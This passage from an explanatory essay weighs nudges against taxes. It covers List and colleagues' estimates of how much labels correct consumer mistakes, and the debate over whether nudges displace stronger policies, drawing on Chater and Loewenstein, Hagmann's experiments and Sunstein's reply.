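List and colleagues used these results to check their own. The car labels corrected about 44% of the average mistake and the drinks labels about 17%. If an electricity nudge also corrects only 44%, the mistake behind a 4.75% response would be about 3.2 cents instead of 1.4, which strengthens the case for a tax. With partial correction, taxes or subsidies still outperformed nudges in the same four markets, and they also did so for cigarettes.

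Nudges may also raise uptake without correcting a mistake. Some of List's flu studies gave people appointments that they had to cancel if they didn't want them, which roughly doubled vaccination. Some of those who came may have been glad of the help, while others may not have bothered to cancel. For the second group, the equivalent subsidy measures how hard the clinic pushed and is a poor measure of what the vaccine was worth to them.

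### Do nudges displace stronger policies?

If taxes do more good than nudges in most markets, nudges could do harm by giving governments an excuse to avoid taxes. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on nudges, made this argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). They distinguish policies that try to change individuals from policies that change the system people live in, such as taxes and regulation. They argue that companies promote individual change to avoid changes to the system. For example, the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. In *An S-Frame Agenda for Behavioral Public Policy Research* (2025), Chater, Loewenstein and David Connolly urged behavioural scientists to work on changes to the system.

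List and colleagues call the concern that nudges displace taxes "warranted in several markets", since a government that chooses a nudge over a tax can lose much of the possible benefit. This shows how much displacement could matter, but not that it happens. The best evidence that it could happen comes from experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, published in 2019. People were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that made green electricity the default. This was also true in an experiment with people involved in making policy. The nudge seems to have given participants hope of solving the problem without much cost.

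Sunstein denies that nudges have to crowd out stronger policies, and can point out that most of the federal regulations his White House office reviewed had nothing to do with nudges. Britain introduced a charge on plastic bags and a tax on sugary drinks within eight years of setting up its nudge unit. The United States barely taxes household electricity, but it had no carbon tax before home energy reports existed either. These examples count against the idea that nudges regularly replace regulation, though they don't show what these governments would have done without nudges.

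Sunstein's side has a further argument when no parliament will pass the better policy. An American government that can't introduce a 20-cent electricity tax has to compare the nudge with doing nothing, and the nudge then looks worthwhile even after subtracting its $54 cost. But political limits depend partly on what voters believe, and Hagmann's experiments suggest a way to change those beliefs. When the researchers told people how little the green default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and people supported the nudge as much as before.
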